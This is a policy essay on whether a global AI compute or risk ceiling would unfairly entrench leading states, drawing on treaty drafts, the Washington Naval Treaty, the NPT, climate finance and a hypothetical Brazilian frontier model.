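Scher and colleagues defend the council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", and only its members would pay for the treaty's regular budget. But a halt does not require a council of two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence and has the same training limits with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, along with ten states elected by region. A majority could order an inspection. The university in Ghana would apply to an international agency, and could go ahead if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days.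 Ghana would be just as far behind, but its rivals would no longer decide its applications alone.

#### The cost to the leaders

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their agreement. The United States would keep its existing models, so it would give up the chance to extend its lead rather than the lead itself. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

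Delay makes the treatment of existing models more important. If governments adopted the draft's limits in December 2026 but exempted systems already in use, the leaders would keep another year of much stronger systems, while a newcomer would still have to stop at 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues recognise that once existing systems are dangerous to run, a treaty must also control how people run them. Such controls would mainly restrict the leaders.

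### Compute and methods

Both drafts rely on counting operations, usually called compute, which can miss much of a leader's advantage. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

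In a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models. South Korean and Californian law use roughly that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI systems in use, reports that the EU already presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose systemic risk.

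*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the largest might have used more. The disclosure does show that a developer can reach the frontier with less compute than many people had assumed, but not that a frontier model would fit under the 2025 draft's limit, which is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶.

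#### One number, two capability limits

Suppose the leader's methods are ten times as efficient as the follower's. If a treaty limits both to 10²⁴ operations, the leader can build a model that the follower would need 10²⁵ to match. The limit is uniform in operations, but it allows the leader more capability, and the follower cannot make up the difference by buying more chips.

Developers treat their methods as valuable. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. For the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

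Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training. This would stop the leader from improving its methods, but it would also stop the follower from discovering what the leader already knows. Their draft includes a list of permitted techniques for supervised training. If the list contained only published techniques, the leader could not use its secret methods in a new model, but the draft leaves open whether listed techniques must be public.

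#### A limit that has to keep falling

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in about seven months at the fastest.

Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit to hold capability steady. A follower that had saved for years to train a model with 10²⁵ operations might find that the limit had dropped below this just as it was ready to start. The follower would see this as another barrier to catching up, but by then 10²⁵ operations would produce a more capable system than the one it had planned.

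Developers can also get around a training limit. *Beyond Training* lists several ways, including reusing parts of existing models and using more compute on each answer after training. Using more compute after training favours companies with many chips, and none of the thresholds the paper examines creates a duty for it. Reuse favours whoever has a strong model to start from, which can include a follower who has downloaded one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. It also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. If the best models are open or easy to imitate, these loopholes may help followers more than leaders.

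#### Limits based on results

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company that reached a limit would pause until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough to continue. Better methods would bring a leader to the limit sooner, but not past it. Followers could catch up while the leader waited, as they could under the cap at 100.

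Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A leader could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its system in other ways. Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements, which a fair limit would need.

Some people are suspicious because leading companies are among those asking for restraint. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. If coordination means stopping at a level that others are also allowed to reach, Anthropic would be giving up part of its lead. If it means that nobody may train new models while Anthropic keeps selling its old ones, the suspicion would be reasonable.

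### The Washington naval ratios

After the First World War, the largest naval powers were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, five of them agreed in Washington to limit the total weight of their capital ships, the biggest class of warship. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

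Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. But the treaty also fixed the American and British lead over Japan in law.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so American negotiators knew that it would settle for less. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not afford a race against a much richer country. He was probably right that a race would have left Japan with less than 60 percent.

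Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to smaller warships, with somewhat better terms for Japan. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi later that year, and he died of his wounds in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference, it demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. The British and Americans replied that they had more coastline and sea routes to defend. Japan walked out in January 1936 and the following year began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

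Japan was therefore objecting to a differentiated limit that favoured the states already ahead, and it demanded a uniform ceiling instead. The unequal ratio was not its only reason for leaving the treaty. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and wanted freedom to act in China, so it might have left even with equal tonnage. But the ratio gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a grievance that was easy to understand. A freeze that held the leader at 100 and a follower at 60 would give the follower's politicians the same ratio to complain about.

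### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is even closer to a ban that spares existing systems. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They qualify because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first did so a little over two years before that date. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

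India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats objected that the treaty strictly controlled states without nuclear weapons but put no firm limit on those that had them. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". India also had security reasons for refusing, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested its first bomb two years later. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to let India buy civilian reactors and fuel, even though it still had not joined the treaty.

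#### Articles IV and VI

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons got two promises in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament.

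Members have kept the promise of Article IV fairly well. About 30 countries have nuclear power, most of them without nuclear weapons. But exporters restrict uranium enrichment technology because it can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Some developing states regard these restrictions as a breach of the bargain. AI would pose the same problem, since a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons.

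The record on Article VI is worse. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, mostly because of American and Russian reductions. But none of the five powers has given up its weapons, and China is building more. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The title of the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) sums up a common complaint.

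States without nuclear weapons also lost some leverage in 1995, when the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. The treaty had originally been set to run for 25 years, and after the extension these states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five powers failed to disarm. A follower negotiating an AI freeze would be wise to insist on an expiry date.

The members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Each time the members were stuck on a single regional issue (Iran in 2026), so the deadlocks do not simply prove that anger over disarmament is wrecking the treaty. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over the treaty's bargain on disarmament,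 non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Even so, nearly every state has joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired weapons outside it. Argentina and Brazil, which once suspected each other of wanting the bomb, both renounced it and opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Each is probably safer than if both had kept the option of building one.

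Followers would give up more under an AI freeze than they do under the nuclear treaty. Argentina can have electricity, hospitals and universities without a nuclear weapon, but frontier AI itself has many civilian uses. A promise of peaceful benefits would therefore have to cover much more than Article IV does, and followers would lose more if the leaders broke it.

### What followers gain from a ceiling

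A follower should compare a ceiling with what would happen without one. Suppose that without a ceiling, the leader's systems would create a 1 in 100 yearly risk of catastrophe, and the follower's less capable systems a 1 in 1,000 risk. If each accepts a limit of 1 in 10,000, the follower's people face a total risk of about 0.02 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. The leader's restraint accounts for about 92 percent of that reduction.

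Even a freeze can leave a follower better placed than a race would. Suppose both states would otherwise improve by 50 percent a year. After two years the leader would be at 225 and the follower at 135, a gap of 90 instead of the 40 under a freeze. The gap might grow faster if the leader's AI systems helped build their successors, the effect that METR was trying to measure at Anthropic.

The result changes if the follower is catching up. If the leader would improve by 20 percent a year and the follower by 60 percent, they would reach 144 and about 154 after two years, so a freeze would stop the follower shortly before it took the lead. A close rival therefore has the most convincing case that a freeze kicks away the ladder. China may be such a rival, if Scher and colleagues are right that its best company is only six months behind. Malawi is not a close rival, and its stronger complaint would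 be about access to existing systems.

A rule can benefit people and still be unfair to them. A worker who takes a badly paid job to avoid hunger is better off with the job, but the employer may still be exploiting him. Likewise, followers can reasonably accept a ceiling for the sake of safety and still object to its terms.

### Whether a laxer limit would be a remedy

Under a cap of 100, a follower doesn't need a laxer limit to catch up. With a limit of 120, it could overtake the leader and would then have the most dangerous systems in the world.

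Under a freeze, exempting the followers would close the gap but raise the total risk. Suppose a state with systems at 100 creates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a state at 60 creates a tenth of that. With one leader and ten followers, the total risk under the freeze is about 2 in 10,000. If all ten followers use an exemption to reach 100, it rises to about 11 in 10,000. If the leader came down to 60 instead, the gap would also close, and the total risk would be about 1.1 in 10,000. Leaders would strongly resist this, but their resistance is a matter of bargaining power and does not make the riskier solution fairer.

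A laxer limit does little for a follower whose problem is the cost of proving compliance. It would still have to pay for tests to show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Excusing it from the tests would save it $50 million, but nobody would then know how dangerous its system was. Other states could give it the money for the tests without accepting more risk.

A compute limit is the only kind that could fairly and safely be higher for followers. If a follower's methods are a tenth as efficient as the leader's, limits of 10²⁵ operations for the follower and 10²⁴ for the leader would allow both the same capability, and so hold both to the same risk limit.

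This arrangement would be fragile, however. If the follower hired a few of the leader's engineers, or stole their code, it could soon use the leader's methods with ten times the leader's compute. Inspectors would also have to know how efficient each side was, which is the kind of information Anthropic did not want its competitors to read. Measuring capability directly would be better, if testers can do it reliably.

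A permanent exemption might also drive the leader out of the treaty. A government that has to stop at 100 while a rival goes on to 120 has an obvious reason to leave, much as American senators refused emission limits that did not bind China. The follower would then lose the leader's restraint, which in the earlier example provided 92 percent of its gain in safety. A temporary exemption that ended when the follower reached 100 would be easier for a leader to accept. It would resemble the Montreal Protocol's delayed deadlines, but be tied to a capability level instead of a date. It would still add risk while the follower was catching up.

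## One limit with unequal burdens

Governments could avoid the added risk of an exemption by applying the same ceiling to every frontier system from the start. They would then vary who has to act first, who pays and who gets help. A rich host state might owe inspections, money and access to its models, while a poor state without developers might at first owe little more than a law against unlicensed training.

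Such an arrangement should keep the world's total risk within an agreed amount without simply preserving the incumbents' lead. Giving each host the same ceiling does not guarantee a safe total, because the total can rise with each new host. Governments would have to lower the ceiling as the number of hosts grew, just as equal shares of a risk budget shrink when more hosts divide it.

### Duties that depend on the system

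Stauffacher's proposal, which the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July 2026, puts a layer of voluntary technical cooperation between a narrow binding core and the matters left to each state. This layer would include shared testing methods, common formats for reporting incidents, and mutual recognition, under which a test passed in one country counts in another. This could help latecomers a good deal. A company in Kenya that passed a recognised test at home would not have to pay for a second one in Japan.

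In the bank rules that Stauffacher takes as his model, regulators identify the most important banks by their size, how closely they are tied to other banks, how complex they are and how easily others could replace them. These banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own failure. A small savings bank has no such duties, whether it is in Peru or Germany.

Bank regulators also gave some countries more time. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, required banks whose failure could threaten the global financial system to hold more capital and debt that could absorb losses if they failed. Banks based in rich countries had to meet the full standard by 2022, and those based in emerging economies by 2028. Only four banks qualified for the delay at the time, all of them Chinese, including the world's largest by assets. China's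 less developed bond market gave regulators a reason for the delay, but the example shows that a delay based on a bank's home country can favour even the largest firms.

For AI, Stauffacher would combine a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations with demonstrated capability well beyond earlier systems. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a system had to meet both conditions, the binding rules would not cover those models, however capable they were. Covering any system that meets either condition would be safer. Stauffacher also wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly.

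With that change, the binding core could apply the same limit to every dangerous system, wherever its developer was based. It would also partly answer the charge that limits favour incumbents, if it covered the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones. But complying with the same rule still costs a small Brazilian company a larger share of its budget than it costs a large Californian one.

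### The proposed framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims and principles first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they did on climate. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, with a safety protocol that sorts systems into four tiers.

| Risk to the world | Who may build and run the system |
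|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers and users, under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until it can be made safer |

No state, however poor, could allow an unacceptably risky system under its control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want states to accept global risks only when global benefits justify them, so a large gain for one country would not be enough. They leave the numbers to politicians but suggest looking at other industries, such as nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe reactor core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI ceiling should probably be much stricter, since even a very bad reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed.

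The joint laboratory would help with both tests. Twenty states that built a system together would add one host to the total instead of twenty, and they would have less reason to race each other. The tiers apply to existing systems as well as proposed ones, so an American company could not keep a third-tier system for itself while forbidding others to build one. That is a much better answer to the incumbency charge than a freeze, but it also gives the leading companies a reason to oppose the tiers. A lot would depend on who controlled the laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call for a globally representative process but do not specify the votes. If the United States and China could each veto what the laboratory built, other members would be paying for a project they did not control.

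The order of negotiations is a bigger problem. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give early priority to the safety protocol and leave access to AI and the sharing of its benefits to separate protocols. Kyoto's targets came five years after the climate convention. A similar gap here would leave poorer states bound by the ceiling while the promised help was still being negotiated. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that governments can work on several protocols at once, and that states are more likely to honour promises to share wealth if they make them before the wealth exists.

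Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think a framework convention on AI could work if it combined a wide scope with specific obligations on points where states already agree. Those obligations could include free testing and some guaranteed access. Putting them in the safety protocol would be better than waiting for a separate agreement. Stauffacher likewise wants risk duties and access in a single bargain.

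### Earlier duties for hosts, later ones for others

The states that already host frontier developers should have the earliest deadlines, because they create nearly all the present risk. Suppose two hosts each create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If they take two extra years to comply with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, the world faces an additional risk of about 0.4 percent. A hundred states without frontier developers could take the same two years to set up their regulators without adding any risk, as long as nobody trains or releases a frontier system there in the meantime.

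This suggests delaying the institutions but not the ceiling. A workable schedule might be as follows:

- In the first year, every state prohibits the training or release of a frontier system without an international licence. Host states also open their existing systems to inspection.
- By the third year, every state has an office that receives reports of accidents and near misses.
- By the eighth year, states that want to license systems themselves have their own trained evaluators. Others can keep using the international agency.

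Under the Cass-Beggs proposal, the agency would make the delay safe by licensing and auditing developers directly in countries that have no accredited body. Rwanda could then comply without employing any bioweapons specialists. During the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay, by contrast, developing countries could keep using the restricted chemicals.

The schedule would also have to cover modified models. Stauffacher wants international aid to focus on adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health, which he thinks would provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost of training. That is sensible, but adapting a powerful open model can also damage its safeguards. A model modified to improve its Swahili should not need the full set of tests again, but if the changes could make it more dangerous, the agency should test it before release, even in the first year.

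Early deadlines would also restrain the incumbents first. An American company whose existing system failed inspection would have to fix or withdraw it, and in the meantime a follower could catch up. Once the incumbents had passed, however, they would know how to satisfy the inspectors and newcomers would not. Hosts should therefore have to share the safety methods they relied on to get a licence. Companies will resist this, because some of those methods also make their systems more capable.

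### A fund for testing and oversight

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states have no means of testing AI for safety. Money is part of the reason. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias puts the 2025 budgets of AI safety institutes at $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the European Union and $36.5 million in Canada. Initial allocations for comparable work were about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India, which has 35 times Canada's population.

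Raising both Brazil and India to Canada's level would cost about $64 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 14 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Some tests are also cheap. Dias reports that Stanford University researchers comparing 30 models spent about $38,000 on access to the closed ones and used 19,500 hours of processor time to run the open ones. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs far more because it takes specialists and laboratories.

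Countries that train AI specialists can find it hard to keep them. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. If a fund bought computers but did not pay competitive salaries, the evaluators it trained would probably leave for better-paid jobs in places like California. Ten small countries might do better to share one institute than to each run their own.

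A common rule would also protect small states from pressure. Dias notes that the EU's testing requirements provoked tariff threats, and that most developing countries could not withstand them. Ghana on its own would find it hard to demand safety documents from an American company, but much easier if the United States had accepted the same requirement.

The money could come from voluntary contributions or from a charge on developers. Camelli and de Mooij propose a voluntary trust fund, mainly for access to computing and data. They also report that the UN's Global Dialogue received no new regular budget. The Dialogue does not negotiate treaties either, so it is a weak base for both the fund and the binding bargain that Stauffacher wants.

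A charge would be more reliable. At 0.5 percent, a developer spending $40 billion a year on computing would contribute $200 million, not much less than the combined $234.5 million budgets of the American, British, European and Canadian institutes. The payment should go to the agency, which would choose the evaluators so that companies could not pick lenient ones.

Paying for tests does not lower risk if the tests are bad, but it makes hidden breaches of the ceiling less likely. It more directly answers the charge that the rules favor incumbents, because the $50 million test that would take a quarter of a small developer's budget would now cost that developer nothing.

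### The $100 billion climate promise

The main doubt about this arrangement is that developing countries would be held to the ceiling without getting the help. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) puts the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. Donors therefore fell about $27 billion short over those two years, before passing the target in 2022. Axios' *Industrialized countries meet $100B climate finance pledge, two years late* (2024) reports that the delay caused resentment and made developing countries doubt later promises.

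The totals have kept rising since, according to IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded* (2026), but the poorest countries have received little of the money.

| Year | Total | To low-income countries | Loans as a share of public finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $11.1 billion | 69% |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 73% |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $9.6 billion | 67% |

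Low-income countries got about 7 percent of total climate finance in 2024. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) also reports that only a quarter of the money went to adaptation, such as flood defences, down from a third in 2020. eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* adds that public finance fell by 2.6 percent in 2024, while private finance grew by a third.

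The official totals count a loan at its full value, although the borrower has to pay it back. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, from a European network that campaigns on debt, criticises this method and reports that more than half of the finance for the least developed countries came as loans. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report*, written with the charity CARE, estimates that the finance reported for 2022 was truly worth only $28–35 billion. Such estimates are also low because donors often exaggerate how much of a project concerns the climate, according to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Short Changed* (2026). Oxfam campaigns for more aid, and a cheap loan for a solar farm is still useful. But the gap between the official $116 billion and Oxfam's $35 billion comes mostly from a dispute about what the donors had promised, which they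 could have settled in 2009.

Foreign aid, like climate finance, has been disappointing. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023.

Late funding would matter more for AI than for climate. If money for evaluators came two years late, a developer could train the same system with a ninth of the computation, even at the slowest rate of progress in *The Closing Window*. Checking whether donors have paid is also slow. The $100 billion goal expired at the end of 2025, and the OECD does not expect the data for that year before 2027. Developed countries have already agreed to take the lead in providing at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

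A fund for AI testing has some advantages over climate finance. It needs hundreds of millions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions, and donors would be buying protection for their own citizens. Negotiators could also avoid the mistakes of climate finance by requiring grants, since a testing laboratory has no revenue to repay a loan, and by collecting the first payments before the ceiling takes effect.

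Governments would also need to decide what happens when donors fail to pay. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing state that gets too little help can be excused for missing its targets. Copying this rule for the AI ceiling would be dangerous, because a donor that underpaid could then cause someone else to release an unsafe system. Governments could instead excuse the poor state's late paperwork and suspend new licences for the donor's own developers until the donor paid. Failure to pay would then make the world safer, and the donor would lose its lead. It is unclear whether the United States or China would sign such a clause.

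### Sharing use without the means to build

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that leading states and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. A poor country might get chips and training data, cheap access to a leading model, or a share of the profits.

Sharing resources gives other states the most independence but can add frontier developers. Suppose three hosts each run a risk of 1 in 100,000, and they give seven other states enough chips, code and engineers to become hosts under the same ceiling. Total risk rises from 3 to 10 in 100,000. Dennis and colleagues also warn that more competition could tempt developers to skip safety tests, so each host's risk might rise too.

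A country can use a model without being able to build one. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people in other countries send it questions through an API, which lets one computer program use another. The developer can also limit how customers modify the model and block those who misuse it. If the three hosts shared only the use of their models, the number of hosts would stay at three. More users would mean more attempts at misuse, but even if this raised each host's risk by a fifth, the total would be 3.6 in 100,000 instead of 10. Under a strict ceiling, the hosts would have to improve their safeguards enough to offset the increase.

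Price is one obstacle to using leading models. In early 2025, a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Host states could require or subsidise lower prices. But people without electricity or an internet connection couldn't use even a cheaper subscription, so Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure, which is useful anyway and adds little risk.

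A more serious objection is that the supplier can cut customers off. Dennis and colleagues worry that a leading state could let a country come to depend on its AI, then threaten to withdraw access unless the country changed an unrelated policy. War can also interrupt the service. Stauffacher reports that strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that were not involved in the conflict.

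A guarantee would therefore need more than a promise to keep selling. Countries could sign contracts with suppliers in at least two rival host states, or run the models in a regional data centre that several countries owned. Such a centre could let hospitals and companies use a model without letting them copy its weights, although each additional site would give thieves another target. Countries could also keep a good open model as a backup. Stauffacher cites Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its weights, data and training methods.

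Regional centres could also rent out computing for research. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers check what kind of work customers are doing, so that nobody secretly trains a high-risk model on shared computers. This would protect the ceiling, but it would also let outsiders watch what a country's researchers were doing. The checks would be easier to accept if American researchers faced them too.

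Access to the leader's systems only partly answers the incumbency charge. If the leader's systems are at 100 and the follower's at 60, the follower's farmers and doctors can use a system at 100, but its engineers are no closer to building one. That is probably a good bargain for Malawi. A country with a serious AI industry will want a way to become a producer, either by partnering in a joint laboratory or by building its own system under the common ceiling.

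Sharing profits adds no hosts and lets recipients spend the money on whatever they need most, but it also does the least to reduce the incumbents' power. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Poorer countries would benefit if those profits came, but the companies would still decide what to build.

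Sharing might discourage a race or encourage one. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state sure of getting the benefits has less reason to start a risky project. But they also cite research suggesting that sharing the technology itself can bring a follower close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. This is another reason to begin by sharing use of the technology rather than the technology itself.

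### A first frontier model in Brazil

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train the country's first frontier model for $2 billion. Three other states already host systems with the same capability, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and governments have agreed on a world total of 5 in 100,000. The company's first design would have a risk of 1 in 10,000. It could reduce this to 1 in 100,000 by spending nine more months and $150 million on the work. Testing costs $50 million in either case.

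| | Laxer limit for Brazil | Same limit, shared costs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the Brazilian system | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| World total | 13 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Release | After testing | Nine months later |
| Testing | Company pays $50 million | Fund pays $50 million |
| Extra safety work | None | $150 million, mostly from the fund |

Unlike the common limit, the laxer limit breaks the agreed total. If a catastrophe would kill 80 million people spread evenly across the world, the difference of 9 in 100,000 amounts to an average of 7,200 deaths a year, about 190 of them in Brazil.

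The Brazilian company should get help because it has less money and because its competitors grew large before anyone made them pass such tests. Both reasons weaken as the company grows, so the help should end once it can afford the work itself. Other countries should not have to pay 97 percent of the bill just because 97 percent of the people protected live there. Most of the people whom an American developer endangers also live abroad, and nobody thinks they should pay for its safety work.

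Brazil would still bear a cost. If the company expected to earn $400 million in its first year, a nine-month delay would cost it about $300 million in sales. Brazilian hospitals and businesses would lose much less, because they would have guaranteed use of equally capable foreign systems. The company would also benefit from the common limit, because other countries would recognise its licence, whereas they might refuse a model approved under a laxer rule.

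The arrangement leaves room for one more host at the same ceiling. A sixth host would raise the total to 6 in 100,000, so all six, including the American and Chinese hosts, would have to reduce their risk by one-sixth. Existing hosts could not exclude a newcomer to keep their old allowance.

If the fund never paid, the company would have to pay $200 million itself, a tenth of the cost of its model. That would be unfair and might stop the project, but it would not raise the world's risk above 4 in 100,000.
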